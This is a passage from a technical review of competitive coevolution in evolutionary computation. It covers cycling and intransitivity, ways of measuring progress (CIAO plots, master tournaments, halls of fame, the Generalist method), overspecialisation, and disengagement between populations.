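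In the disc game, each player is a point on a plane. A player at (*x*₁, *x*₂) earns *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁ against an opponent at (*y*₁, *y*₂). The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are a quarter-turn apart. Each beats the next, the last beats the first, and opposite points draw. The robots' loop has the same structure, with chasing predators at (1, 0), followed by waiting prey, ambushing predators and moving prey. Players on a straight line that misses the origin, such as (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), form an ordinary ranking, with (1, 0) at the top.

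If a game has an equilibrium in which every strategy has a positive share, a population following the replicator equation almost always returns repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to its starting mixture. When the game reduces to a single disc, as rock-paper-scissors does, the population follows a regular cycle. With several discs, the cycles interact and can become chaotic. No continuous measure of the population can keep rising, because it would have to fall again each time the population returned. Evolution in such a game therefore does not maximise anything, even though strategies that do better than average are always spreading.

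If there is no such equilibrium, at least one strategy is dominated, meaning that some alternative does better whatever the opponents play, and selection eliminates it. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. If a share *d* of the population played it, those players would earn 1 − *d* on average, and their share would grow as *ḋ* = *d*(1 − *d*) until almost everyone played it. A population can therefore improve for a while by eliminating poor strategies, and then circle among those that are left.

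These results assume a very large population, continuous time and no mutation, so they can't predict when a particular strategy will return in a run with 100 robots. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that when time is discrete, the population moves away from the equilibrium, as in the table above.

### Is the task to blame?

Returning to abandoned strategies may not be a failure of coevolution, because there may have been nothing better to find. If every strategy the robots are capable of loses to another, it makes sense to switch when the opponents change. Risi and Togelius (2014) similarly argue in *Neuroevolution in Games* that coevolution's success depends heavily on the domain and on how far a player's results against one opponent predict its results against others. In one experiment they cite, coevolving a controller for Ms. Pac-Man was much easier than coevolving one for the team of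 ghosts that hunts her.

The experiment with the second camera supports the objection, because better senses reduced cycling under the same selection scheme. Reynolds's results fit it too, since his version of tag had a best strategy and the players approached it. But the test with opponents from all previous generations is evidence against it. The robots had the same bodies and sensors as before and used the same classes of strategy, yet they refined their strategies instead of switching. So improvement was possible in the original task, but selection against recent opponents had not produced it.

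Even rock-paper-scissors has a best strategy if the designer wants a player that no opponent can exploit. A player that chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even, on average, against everyone. But the population's average payoff is also zero, so under the replicator equation the share of such players would neither grow nor shrink, and the shares of the other strategies would keep cycling.

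## How is real progress told from apparent progress?

A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors keeps adapting without getting better at the game. A designer who sees only scores against current opponents cannot tell it from a population that is improving. To distinguish them, she has to test candidates against opponents from outside the current generation, and the result depends on which opponents she chooses.

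### What a score can hide

Suppose one number measured each robot's skill, and a predator of skill *a* caught prey of skill *b* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Some invented cases:

| | Predator skill | Prey skill | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both improve | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Only the predators improve | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Both get worse, the prey faster | −1 | −2 | 73% |

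In the last row, the predators' score rises even though they have become worse.

Such misleading scores result from the Red Queen effect. Like Van Valen's hypothesis, the effect is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Some authors instead use the name for populations that keep adapting to each other without any general improvement. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, considers this use slightly inappropriate because Van Valen's hypothesis does not rule out long-term progress.

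### Better against whom?

Miconi argues that nobody can call one candidate better than another without specifying the opponents. For example, player A might beat everyone except Z, while Z beats only A. Z would be the better player judged by their direct contest, but that is hardly what a designer means by "better". The designer needs a reference set of opponents and a rule for combining the results, such as the average score.

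Progress in competitive coevolution can be local, historical or global, depending on which opponents it is measured against. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against those of earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper while everyone else plays rock makes local progress but no global progress, because both moves have an average score of zero against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

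Designers usually want global progress, meaning a gain in objective fitness. They have to estimate it from a sample of opponents, and the main methods differ in where that sample comes from.

### Contests against ancestors

Cliff and Miller introduced one method in 1995. After a run, the experimenter matches the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of that generation and of every earlier one. The results, shaded on a grid, form a triangular CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponents"). If a population has improved steadily, its best individuals beat older opponents by wider margins than recent ones, and the shading changes gradually. If strategies disappear and return at regular intervals, the plot has diagonal bands, because individuals beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones.

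Real plots are seldom this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature, none of which had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular pattern of lines and rectangles that they call tartan.

They did produce bands themselves by coevolving two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, whose genes set the probability of each move. A full cycle took about 40 generations. But they found that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce tartan. A rectangle means only that neither side's best player changed much for a while. For example, if both sides' best players play rock from generation 50, and one switches to paper at generation 55 and the other to scissors at generation 60, the plot shows a uniform block of 5 by 10 generations.

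Cartlidge and Bullock therefore warn against treating a tartan pattern as proof of cycling, as some researchers had done, and recommend looking at the strategies as well. In their own game, they marked every generation in which the best player on one side chose paper, or the best on the other chose rock, more than 66% of the time, and the marks recurred in a regular sequence. Nolfi and Floreano's claim that their robots cycled has more support than a tartan plot alone would give it, because they also watched the robots and identified the strategies that returned.

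### Contests against the future

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to opponents from later generations. In their master tournament, the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation in the run. For 100 generations, this takes 10,000 contests. If both sides had improved throughout, predators would beat nearly all earlier prey and lose to nearly all later ones, and a grid of the results would split into a triangle of wins and a triangle of losses.

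In the grid for their original experiment, wins were scattered about equally over both halves. The average over ten runs was also flat. In single runs the robots sometimes improved for a while and then suddenly got worse, but these changes came at different times in different runs, so they didn't show in the average.

The number of contests in a full tournament grows with the square of the number of generations. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, rebuilt Sims's cube contest and ran it for 500 generations, so a full tournament would have taken 250,000 contests. They used only every tenth champion, which cut this to 2,500. Stanley and Miikkulainen's method needs even fewer contests because it records a new champion only if it beats every champion already on record, but it discards most of the detail.

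The sampled tournament revealed a loss that the scores would have hidden. In one run, the second population had a champion at about generation 110 that could beat all 50 sampled champions of the first population, including those from later generations. Another creature replaced it because it had a better margin against the current opponent, and the first population then evolved a way to beat the replacement.

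### Champions from other runs

Miconi and Channon matched the champions of two runs, four populations in all, so that each champion faced 150 opponents. The best were from about generations 340 and 360 of the second population, and they beat nearly all the others. The champion from generation 110 had an equally perfect record within its own run but won far fewer contests in this wider test, so the second population had not lost its best creature.

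The test also reversed the comparison between two other populations. The first had several champions that beat every opponent in their own run, and the second had none. But the first population did much worse than the second against opponents from both runs from about generation 100 onwards. Its champions had presumably faced weaker opponents in their own run.

Researchers use similar cross-tests to compare algorithms. They run each algorithm several times, pick the best predators and prey from each run, and match them across algorithms. If predators from algorithm X catch Y's prey more often than they catch X's prey, this suggests that X produces better prey, but it doesn't show that X produces better predators. Comparing predators requires testing both algorithms' predators on the same prey. A cross-test also can't detect a weakness that none of the chosen opponents exploits.

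### The hall of fame

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed saving the best individual of every generation in a "hall of fame" and testing new candidates against these saved individuals. This is the simplest kind of archive, a store of past opponents. Nolfi and Floreano used a hall of fame when they drew their robots' opponents from all earlier generations, which weakened cycling. Performance in the master tournaments had been flat on average, but with the hall of fame it rose throughout the run.

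But a hall of fame selects robots for beating past opponents, and the master tournament tests them largely on those same opponents. Miconi and Channon compare judging creatures against opponents from their own run to confusing a training set with a test set.

Nolfi and Floreano took the best predator and the best prey from each of ten runs with a hall of fame and ten without, and matched them against each other. For the original robots, the hall of fame tended to produce more general strategies, but the advantage was smaller than the master tournaments had suggested.

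They then repeated the comparison with a camera on the prey. The hall of fame again gave better master tournament results, but robots evolved without it now tended to win the cross-tests. Predators evolved without a hall of fame did better against both groups of prey. Each group of prey did better than the other against predators from its own kind of run. Results varied a lot between runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

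One likely reason is that the archive keeps growing. By generation 100, ten opponents drawn uniformly at random from all earlier generations include on average only one from the last ten. In what Miconi calls "ossification", new opponents have less and less influence, and the search comes to resemble ordinary evolution with a fixed fitness function.

Success against a population's own past opponents is therefore a proxy for general skill. A hall of fame selects for that success directly, and the robots with cameras got better at beating past opponents without becoming better than robots selected against recent opponents.

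### Testing on opponents held back

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) cites this experiment only for the case in which the hall of fame did worse. The paper's own remedy, the Generalist method, uses a standard precaution from machine learning, where developers hold back some data to check whether a system has learned more than its training examples.

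Each side has 80 robots. Ten of them evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, and the program then tests these ten against all 80 opponents. It ranks the ten evolved robots together with the original 80, giving more weight to success against strong opponents, and keeps the top 80. A robot that has improved against its ten training opponents but become worse against the other 70 is likely to drop out. To vary the training opponents, the program sorts all 80 into ten groups by which robots they do well against, and takes the best from each group.

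Simione and Nolfi ran this method five times for 150,000 generations. The predators' score against current prey fell over the run, even though they were improving. The final predators scored about 0.25 out of 1 against current prey, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against current predators and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000.

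One test of global progress matched robots from different generations against opponents from generation 150,000. Predators kept improving significantly on some earlier generations until generation 80,000, and prey until generation 120,000. The opponents came from the same run, so this is weaker evidence of global progress than a test against opponents from independent runs would be.

A control version evaluated every robot against all 80 opponents but had no separate filtering step. It showed no evidence of historical or global progress in 150,000 generations, so facing many opponents at once was apparently not enough to produce either. In cross-tests, the robots evolved with the full method also outperformed those from the control.

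### Four algorithms compared

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, later compared the Generalist method with three methods that use archives. They simulated round robots, 17 centimetres across, in a square arena 3 metres on each side. The prey's wheels could turn slightly faster than the predators'. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

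All four algorithms used the same procedure to improve a robot. In each generation, the program made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent and tested each copy against ten opponents. From the scores, it estimated which changes to the robot's neural network would help most, and adjusted the parent accordingly. The algorithms differed in how they chose opponents and which robots they kept:

- **Archive** is a hall of fame. Each side has one parent. The program draws ten opponents at random from the other side's archive, and adds the best new copy to its own side's archive after every generation.
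- **Maxsolve\*** works the same way but limits each archive to 25,000 robots. Once an archive is full, the program removes one dominated robot per generation. A robot is dominated if another in the archive does at least as well, on average, against the opponents from each of ten phases of the run.
- **Archive\*** has ten parents on each side, which evolve separately but contribute to a shared archive. The aim is to collect more varied opponents.
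- **Generalist** has 80 parents on each side and no archive. Every 20 generations, the program copies ten random parents and picks the ten opponents that do best against them. The copies evolve against those ten for 20 generations and then face all 80. The best copies replace the worst parents that they outperform.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each algorithm ten times, for 75 billion evaluation steps per run. The Generalist's extra tests against all 80 opponents counted towards its total. They then took the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of each run, and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The averages were:

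| Algorithm | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist's champions did significantly better than all the others, and those of Archive\* did significantly better than those of Archive. The difference between Archive and Maxsolve\* was not significant. Standard deviations were between 0.37 and 0.42, so robots from a better algorithm could still do badly in many contests.

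The master tournaments gave similar results. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases. Robots from all four algorithms generally improved against both past and future opponents, but only those evolved with the Generalist did so without setbacks. With Archive and Maxsolve\*, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents going back four phases, but not beyond that.

The Generalist differed from the others in several ways, including the number of parents, so this comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from the filtering. The control in the 2019 study provides some evidence on this, since it also had 80 robots per side and made no lasting progress. But both studies used the same kind of task, and Nolfi helped invent the method that won. Nolfi and Pagliuca leave it to future research to check whether the results hold in other contests.

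Even good Generalist robots had weaknesses that the right opponent could exploit. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other algorithms. Another was effective against most prey but failed against one that moved back and forth, which made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. An Archive\* prey neutralised one predator by circling it anticlockwise, which triggered the same avoidable attack each time.

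### Marker individuals

A designer can also try to hold part of the yardstick still. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, propose that each population should face a marker individual, one opponent that stays in place as a reference for many generations. A candidate's fitness is

*F* = *αB* + (1 − *α*)*G*

where *B* is its score against the marker and *G* is its average score against a random sample of current opponents. The weight *α* is normally 0.9, so the marker counts for most of the score. If a candidate reaches a target score against the marker but falls short of it against the sample, *α* drops towards 0.5.

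Suppose the target is 0.9, and a candidate scores 1.0 against the marker but only 0.8 against the sample. With the settings Shi and colleagues use to illustrate the rule, *α* falls to about 0.65 and the candidate's fitness is 0.93. Its fitness would have been 0.98 with *α* fixed at 0.9, so the rule reduces the reward for specialising in the marker.

The marker is replaced only after the top quarter of the population has exceeded the target for several generations in a row (five in the rock-paper-scissors experiment). The new marker is the current opponent that has survived longest, provided it has also lasted at least five generations.

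Shi and colleagues tested this on two populations of 100 rock-paper-scissors players. With markers, the average strategy settled close to equal use of the three moves. An ordinary coevolutionary algorithm and one with a hall of fame both kept cycling.

In the researchers' wider comparison of seven methods, markers came closest to the equilibrium when the game had 100 moves. But with three moves, a gradient-based method ended about 90 times closer than markers, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. With 1,000 moves, a method that keeps adding strong replies to the strategies found so far ended about ten times closer. The researchers could measure each method's error directly because the equilibrium of each game is known, which is not the case for the predator and prey robots.

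## Why do contestants specialise in beating particular opponents?

In Nolfi and Pagliuca's comparison, one predator caught most prey but spun in place and failed to catch prey that moved back and forth. Presumably few of its training opponents had moved that way. Such overspecialisation is easy to mistake for cycling, because a population may neglect one skill, lose to opponents who exploit that weakness, and then neglect another skill while it improves the first.

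Overspecialisation can occur without intransitivity. In rock-paper-scissors, which is intransitive, every move loses to some other move. An overspecialised population, by contrast, could have evolved a candidate that was good at everything, but selection never rewarded one. Overspecialisation requires only that the contest involves several skills and that current opponents test only some of them.

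### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack studied this problem with "number games", in which each candidate is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better by definition. An experimenter therefore knows each candidate's objective fitness and can compare it with the candidate's score in contests.

Noble describes the experiments in *Co-evolutionary Design II*. In the simplest, candidates were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and selection favoured higher ones. Each of the two populations had 25 candidates, and each candidate faced 15 members of the other population. Both populations reached the maximum.

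Watson and Pollack then gave each candidate ten numbers and decided each contest by the number on which the two contestants differed most. The populations now specialised in a few of the ten at a time, and no true generalists evolved.

A version with two numbers shows how a skill can decay unnoticed. Suppose for simplicity that everyone on the same side is identical:

| | Candidates | Opponents | Difference on skill 1 | Difference on skill 2 | Winner |
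|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | Draw |
| Candidates improve on skill 1 | (8, 4) | (4, 4) | +4 | 0 | Candidates |
| Candidates get worse on skill 2 | (8, 1) | (4, 4) | +4 | −3 | Candidates |
| Opponents improve on skill 2 | (8, 1) | (4, 6) | +4 | −5 | Opponents |

In the third row, the candidates have lost most of their second skill but still win every contest. Selection therefore doesn't favour (8, 4) over (8, 1), and the second skill can fade, just as prey that nothing chases can lose the ability to dodge. The opponents then need to gain only two points to win, which would not have been enough against candidates at (8, 4).

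This two-skill game has no intransitivity, because the player ahead on the skill with the larger difference also has the higher total and always wins. That limits the damage, since a winner can't have lost more on one skill than it gained on the other. With ten skills, a player can win with a much lower total. A candidate with 8 on one skill and 1 on the other nine beats an opponent with 4 on all ten, because it leads by 4 on the first skill and trails by only 3 on each of the others. Its total is 17, and the opponent's is 40.

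With three or more skills, the same rule allows cycles. For example, (3, 0, 1) beats (0, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 0), which beats (3, 0, 1). So the ten-skill experiment alone can't show that specialisation happens without intransitivity, though the two-skill example shows it can. Watson and Pollack conclude that multidimensional skills, together with the gap between perceived and actual performance, are enough to make populations oscillate and fail.

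### Is intransitivity to blame?

Researchers disagree about why contestants overspecialise. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, say that intransitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, underlies overspecialisation. Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, argue that even in games without intransitivity, overspecialisation, which they call focusing, can cause more trouble than intransitivity does. If they are right, some failures that look intransitive may have a different cause.

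As part of their argument, they prove that a large class of coevolution problems can be translated into games in which candidates are points in a space with several dimensions and higher coordinates are better. The numbers game is therefore less artificial than it looks. A payoff table roughly illustrates the translation. If each opponent is one dimension, a candidate's coordinates are its results against those opponents. In the earlier six-opponent example, the parent becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and its offspring (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Neither is better in every dimension, even though the offspring displaced its parent.

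Bucci and Pollack also tested a simple algorithm designed to prevent focusing. Based on the results, they advise designers to be as wary of focusing as of intransitivity.

Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give mathematical support for the view that intransitivity need not stop progress. They analysed an algorithm that keeps one candidate at a time, mutates it at random, and replaces it with the mutant whenever the mutant wins. Each candidate has two skills, and a mutation is equally likely to move it to any point within a distance of 1. If the winner depends only on the differences between the contestants' skills, the candidate's average movement per replacement is the average of all winning mutations.

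The study included Watson's intransitive game, which compares two players on the skill where their scores are closest. The higher score on that skill wins, so (1, 1) beats (0, 3), which beats (3, 2), which beats (1, 1). Despite this cycle, a player who scores higher on both skills always wins, and the algorithm makes steady progress.

In another, the focusing game, a mutant replaces the current candidate if it is higher on either skill. A mutant at (10.5, 9.2) can therefore replace a candidate at (10, 10), and one at (11, 8.4) can then replace that mutant. But mutations that raise both skills also win, and only those that lower both fail, so each skill rises by about 0.14 per replacement on average.

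This result depends on gains and losses being equally likely. If a mutation instead has a 10% chance of raising each skill by 1 and a 50% chance of lowering it by 3, both skills fall by about 0.26 per replacement on average, even though every newcomer beats the candidate it replaces. Real mutations often do more harm than good, so the focusing game may be harder in practice than in the analysis.

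Likewise, intransitivity can clearly do harm, but finding it in a game is not enough to show that it caused a particular failure. In one of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has several numbers, and two players are compared on the number where they are most similar. Noble reports that selection in this game sometimes lowered objective fitness, and more than chance would explain. Funes and Pujals find that when skills have a maximum, their algorithm never settles on the best candidate in an intransitive game, even if one exists.

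### Rewarding candidates for different wins

Adding up wins encourages specialisation because it treats all opponents as interchangeable. Pareto selection avoids this by treating the result against each opponent as a separate objective. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The algorithm keeps candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the payoff table, it would keep both parent and offspring, because the parent beats opponent 4 and the offspring beats opponents 5 and 6.

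Noble and Watson used this method in 2001 to evolve strategies for Texas Hold'em poker, where the value of a tactic such as extreme bluffing depends heavily on who else is playing. According to Noble, the method outperformed a standard coevolutionary algorithm. One strategy it produced never bluffed and, before the shared cards appeared, folded every hand without an ace or a pair.

But Pareto selection can protect only skills that current opponents test. It also becomes less selective as the number of opponents grows. If two candidates each have an independent 50% chance of beating any given opponent, the chance that the first does at least as well as the second against each of ten opponents is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. With 100 opponents, that chance is almost zero, so nearly every candidate survives.

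Another approach is to vary the opponents. Biologists distinguish close coevolution, in which a parasite and its host adapt to each other on one trait or a matching pair of traits, from diffuse coevolution, in which a species adapts to many enemies at once. The hard shells of crustaceans, for example, are a response to predators that break shells in different ways. Noble cites Bullock's suggestion that engineers aim for the diffuse kind, because the close kind tends to produce fragile solutions.

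### Simple tricks that beat sophisticated players

Miconi and Channon call it opportunism when a trivial strategy displaces a sophisticated one by exploiting a single weakness. They found examples in their version of Sims's cube contest, which had two species of 100 creatures each.

Typically, after both species had become fairly capable, one produced a simple creature that exploited a flaw in the opposing champion. Since Sims's scheme scored creatures only against that champion, the simple creature became the new champion of its species, however badly it would have done against other opponents. This upset the rankings on both sides, and evolution had to start over.

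Many creatures had a flaw that Miconi and Channon call "sensor hijacking". A creature might move effectively, but in a way that depended on a sensor tracking its opponent. If the opponent was not in a position the creature's control network had evolved to handle, the movement broke down. The opponent could often win by staying still or falling on its side.

The motionless creature deserved to win by the contest's measure, because it ended up closer to the cube than its disabled rival. But it had no skill at reaching a cube and would have lost to a clumsy creature that ignored its opponent's position. Its behaviour, like that of the tag player that always turned left, counts as specification gaming only if the designer wanted general skill and not just victory over a particular rival.

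Miconi and Channon tried an algorithm designed to make selection more stable. It repeatedly picks two random members of a species, compares their results against the same opponent, and records a defeat for the one that does worse. It replaces any creature with two defeats. The opponent comes from the current population and changes over time, so a trick that works only against one champion should not keep a creature in the population for long.

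To compare the two algorithms, they ran each 12 times and pitted champions that had evolved for the same number of contests against each other. At first, the new algorithm won by a wide margin, largely because the original was unstable. They then made selection in the original harsher, as Sims had done, and removed one type of sensor. The original improved so much that it outperformed the new algorithm. After further changes, the new algorithm caught up late in the runs but took longer to produce good creatures.

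Several things changed at once, so the experiment does not show how much removing the sensors helped. It does show that opportunism depends on the details of selection and of the creatures' bodies, as well as on the contest. Luck also played a part, because even in the improved original, a creature could become champion by winning once with a move that usually failed.

### Programs that fight for memory

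Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured specialisation on a much larger scale using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is circular and typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The computer runs the warriors in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can kill an opponent by placing an illegal instruction where the opponent will run it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, others copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

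The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a large language model from OpenAI, to write new warriors and modify existing ones. At each step of a battle, the survivors share a fixed amount of credit. In a battle between two warriors, each earns 1 if both survive to the end. If one dies halfway through, it earns 0.5 and the survivor earns 1.5.

In the first experiment, they evolved warriors separately against each of 294 warriors written by people. Each search ran for 1,000 steps. The results were:

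| Warriors from the language model | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior without evolution, on average | 1.7% |
| Best of eight without evolution, as a group | 22.1% |
| All evolved warriors, as a group | 89.1% |

As a group, the evolved warriors matched or beat 283 of the 294 human warriors (96.3%), but individually they matched or beat only 27.9% on average. The search could find a warrior that at least drew with almost any given opponent, but that warrior usually lost to most of the others.

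The second experiment introduced a growing list of opponents. The algorithm starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it, then a third to do well in a battle with both, and so on. The earlier winners stay unchanged and form an archive, much like a hall of fame. Within each round, the algorithm sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search did significantly worse.

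Kumar and colleagues ran the algorithm from 96 different human-designed warriors and tested the winner of each round against 317 human-designed warriors. On average, later winners matched or beat a larger share of the 317. One of the best warriors beat about 80% of them and matched or beat about 85%, although Kumar and colleagues chose this example to show what the method can do.

They also varied how many earlier winners each new warrior had to face. Average generality rose even when warriors faced only the winner of the previous round, so a long archive was not essential. But facing ten earlier winners instead of one did reduce intransitivity, cutting the number of rock-paper-scissors loops among three winners by 77%.

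Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human warriors, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The warriors' source code did not become more similar, at least by a numerical measure. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in nature, where unrelated species have evolved eyes or wings by different genetic routes.

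However, the convergence was weak. It was visible only in the combined results of many runs, and the trend suggests that the number of rounds needed for full convergence would grow exponentially. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run, but a growing archive would be expected to cause some of this slowdown.

The test also can't reveal weaknesses that none of the 317 human warriors exploits, and nobody wrote those warriors to defeat the evolved ones. The first experiment suggests that an opponent that exploits a particular warrior may be easy to find, since a search of 1,000 steps was enough to match or beat nearly every human warrior.

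### Go programs that lose to weak players

Self-play has produced Go programs that are much better than any human, but these programs can lose to adversarial policies, which are strategies trained to defeat a particular opponent. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) cites work in which such policies beat superhuman Go programs but lost to human amateurs.

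This is a clear case of intransitivity, because the superhuman program beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats the program. The adversary also resembles the motionless creature that disabled a more capable rival. An adversary that was better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too, so it must have won by exploiting a weakness in the program that amateurs don't share.

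Cebra and Strang's theory may explain why self-play can fail to reveal such weaknesses. They divide one player's advantage over another into a difference in ratings and a cyclic part that ratings cannot explain. Both parts shrink as players become more alike, but under certain conditions the cyclic part shrinks faster. If the differences between players become ten times smaller, the rating part shrinks about tenfold and the cyclic part about a hundredfold. A group of similar players may therefore form an almost perfect ranking even if the game allows many cycles.

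A small invented game shows how an outsider can break that ranking. Each player has two traits, and a player with traits (*a*, *b*) has this advantage over a player with traits (*c*, *d*):

(*a* − *c*) + (*ad* − *bc*)

The first bracket is the difference in ratings, and the second is the cyclic part. If all traits in a population lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the cyclic part is never larger than 0.02, and the player with the higher first trait usually wins. A champion at (0.1, 0) beats an average player at (0, 0) by 0.1. An outsider at (−1, −12) loses to the average player by 1, but beats the champion by 0.1. Matches within the original population would not reveal this weakness in the champion.

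The theory assumes that small changes in a player's traits have small, smooth effects on its results, and that the population has not settled at an equilibrium where cycles can persist. It does not model how Go programs learn, so it gives only a possible explanation. But Cebra and Strang mention that other researchers found cycles in Go by training players to be diverse as well as strong. This fits the idea that cycles were always possible but were hidden by the usual choice of players.

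A program can have a nearly perfect record against other versions of itself and still have very poor worst-case performance, meaning its result against the most damaging opponent. A program that beats 999 of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the last has an average score of 99.9% and a worst-case score of zero. If self-play never produces the kind of player that beats it, the program's training record won't reveal the weakness. Adding that opponent to the training set would reward the program for fixing this weakness, but the record would still not show how the program performs against other kinds of opponent missing from the set.

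## What happens when one side becomes too strong?

A Go program that always loses to one adversary can still learn from its games against everyone else. If it lost to every opponent, the result would be disengagement, also called loss of gradient. The winning side would stop improving too, because opponents that win every contest all have the same score.

Even the species that never challenged its rival in Sims's cube contest received graded scores, but many contests record only wins and losses.

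### How the scores come to tie

Cartlidge describes the process in a system where parasites have the advantage. Suppose 20 of 25 parasites beat every host, and the other five sometimes lose to the better hosts. Only those five produce results that separate good hosts from bad ones. But they also score lower than the unbeaten parasites, so they leave few offspring, and after a few generations no parasite ever loses. Every host then scores 0, every parasite scores 1, and the algorithm is in effect picking parents at random.

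Both populations then drift. Most random changes to a good design make it worse, so drift does the most damage to populations that were already good.

The numbers game shows how fast this can happen. In Cartlidge's version, each candidate is a string of 100 bits, and the string with more ones wins. Each bit mutates with probability *m*, and a mutation sets it to 1 with probability *β* and to 0 otherwise. Without selection, the number of ones, *n*, changes on average by *m*(100*β* − *n*) per generation. If *m* is 0.03 and *β* is 0.5, the offspring of a host with 90 ones have 88.8 on average, and its descendants after 50 generations average about 59.

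Some ties occur because the designer has succeeded. Once a population of sorting networks can sort every list, all the lists score zero. But the lists then drift and may become easier to sort, so a network may lose some of its ability without scoring lower. Other ties occur by chance, when two hosts have met only unbeatable parasites but would have scored differently against others. Cartlidge notes that this weaker kind of disengagement is hard to distinguish from the full kind during a run.

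### Contests that favour one side

Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. A random sorting network will fail to sort almost any jumbled list, and a network that sorts most lists is hard to find. Early in a chase, escaping is often easier than catching.

Cartlidge built this imbalance into the numbers game through mutation. Hosts had a *β* of 0.5 and parasites a *β* of 0.75 or 0.9, so mutation alone gave parasites more 1s. Each population had 25 members, which all started as strings of 0s. Each candidate faced five random opponents.

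In a typical run with a parasite *β* of 0.75, both sides came close to 100 ones and then disengaged twice. The second disengagement lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500. Hosts drifted towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75 until the populations met again by chance. With a *β* of 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered.

A rough calculation explains the difference. After long drift, each bit is a 1 with probability *β*. A host then has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of matching or beating a given parasite if the parasites' *β* is 0.75, and about a 1 in 50 billion chance if it is 0.9.

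Larger populations and more opponents per candidate made disengagement rarer but did not eliminate it. Cartlidge also replaced the coevolving parasites with random ones, redrawn every generation. Most were far too strong or too weak to distinguish between the hosts, yet the hosts stayed at around 60 ones. Coevolving hosts did much better than this while engaged, with about 90 ones, but worse when disengaged, with about 50.

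### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

An early remedy was Rosin's phantom parasite, which slightly lowers the score of any parasite that beats every opponent. Another, the Φ function, applies to the task in which a rule must identify whether a row of cells has more 0s or 1s. Rows with almost equal numbers of each are the hardest, so a row that defeats a rule scores higher the further it is from an even split. The Φ function works well, but the designer has to know in advance what makes a test hard.

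Cartlidge and Bullock wanted a remedy that would work in any contest, and took the idea from biology. When the myxoma virus reached Australia in 1950, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the virus had become less deadly, partly because a rabbit that survives longer has more time to pass it on. Parasites in coevolutionary algorithms usually face no such pressure to become less deadly, since their scores rise with every host they beat.

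Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, calculate a parasite's fitness as

*f*(*x*, *v*) = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

Here *v* is the virulence, between 0.5 and 1, and *x* is the parasite's score divided by the highest parasite score in that generation. The formula equals 1 − (1 − *x*/*v*)², so fitness peaks at 1 when *x* equals *v* and falls on either side.

| Virulence | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.75 | *x* = 1 |
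|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| *v* = 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| *v* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The parasites keep their usual ranking at *v* = 1, but at *v* = 0.5 the best parasite ranks no higher than one that loses every contest.

Because of the division, *x* equals a parasite's share of victories only when the best parasite wins every contest. If the best wins 60%, a virulence of 0.75 favours parasites that win 45%. Later descriptions of the method sometimes omit this condition and state that *v* = 0.5 favours parasites that win exactly half their contests.

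With *v* at 0.75 from the start, typical runs of the numbers game stayed engaged, even when the parasites' *β* was 0.9. Cartlidge then compared the methods at many settings, with 50 runs of 600 generations for each. The phantom parasite reduced disengagement, but virulences of 0.75 and 0.5 reduced it more when the imbalance was large.

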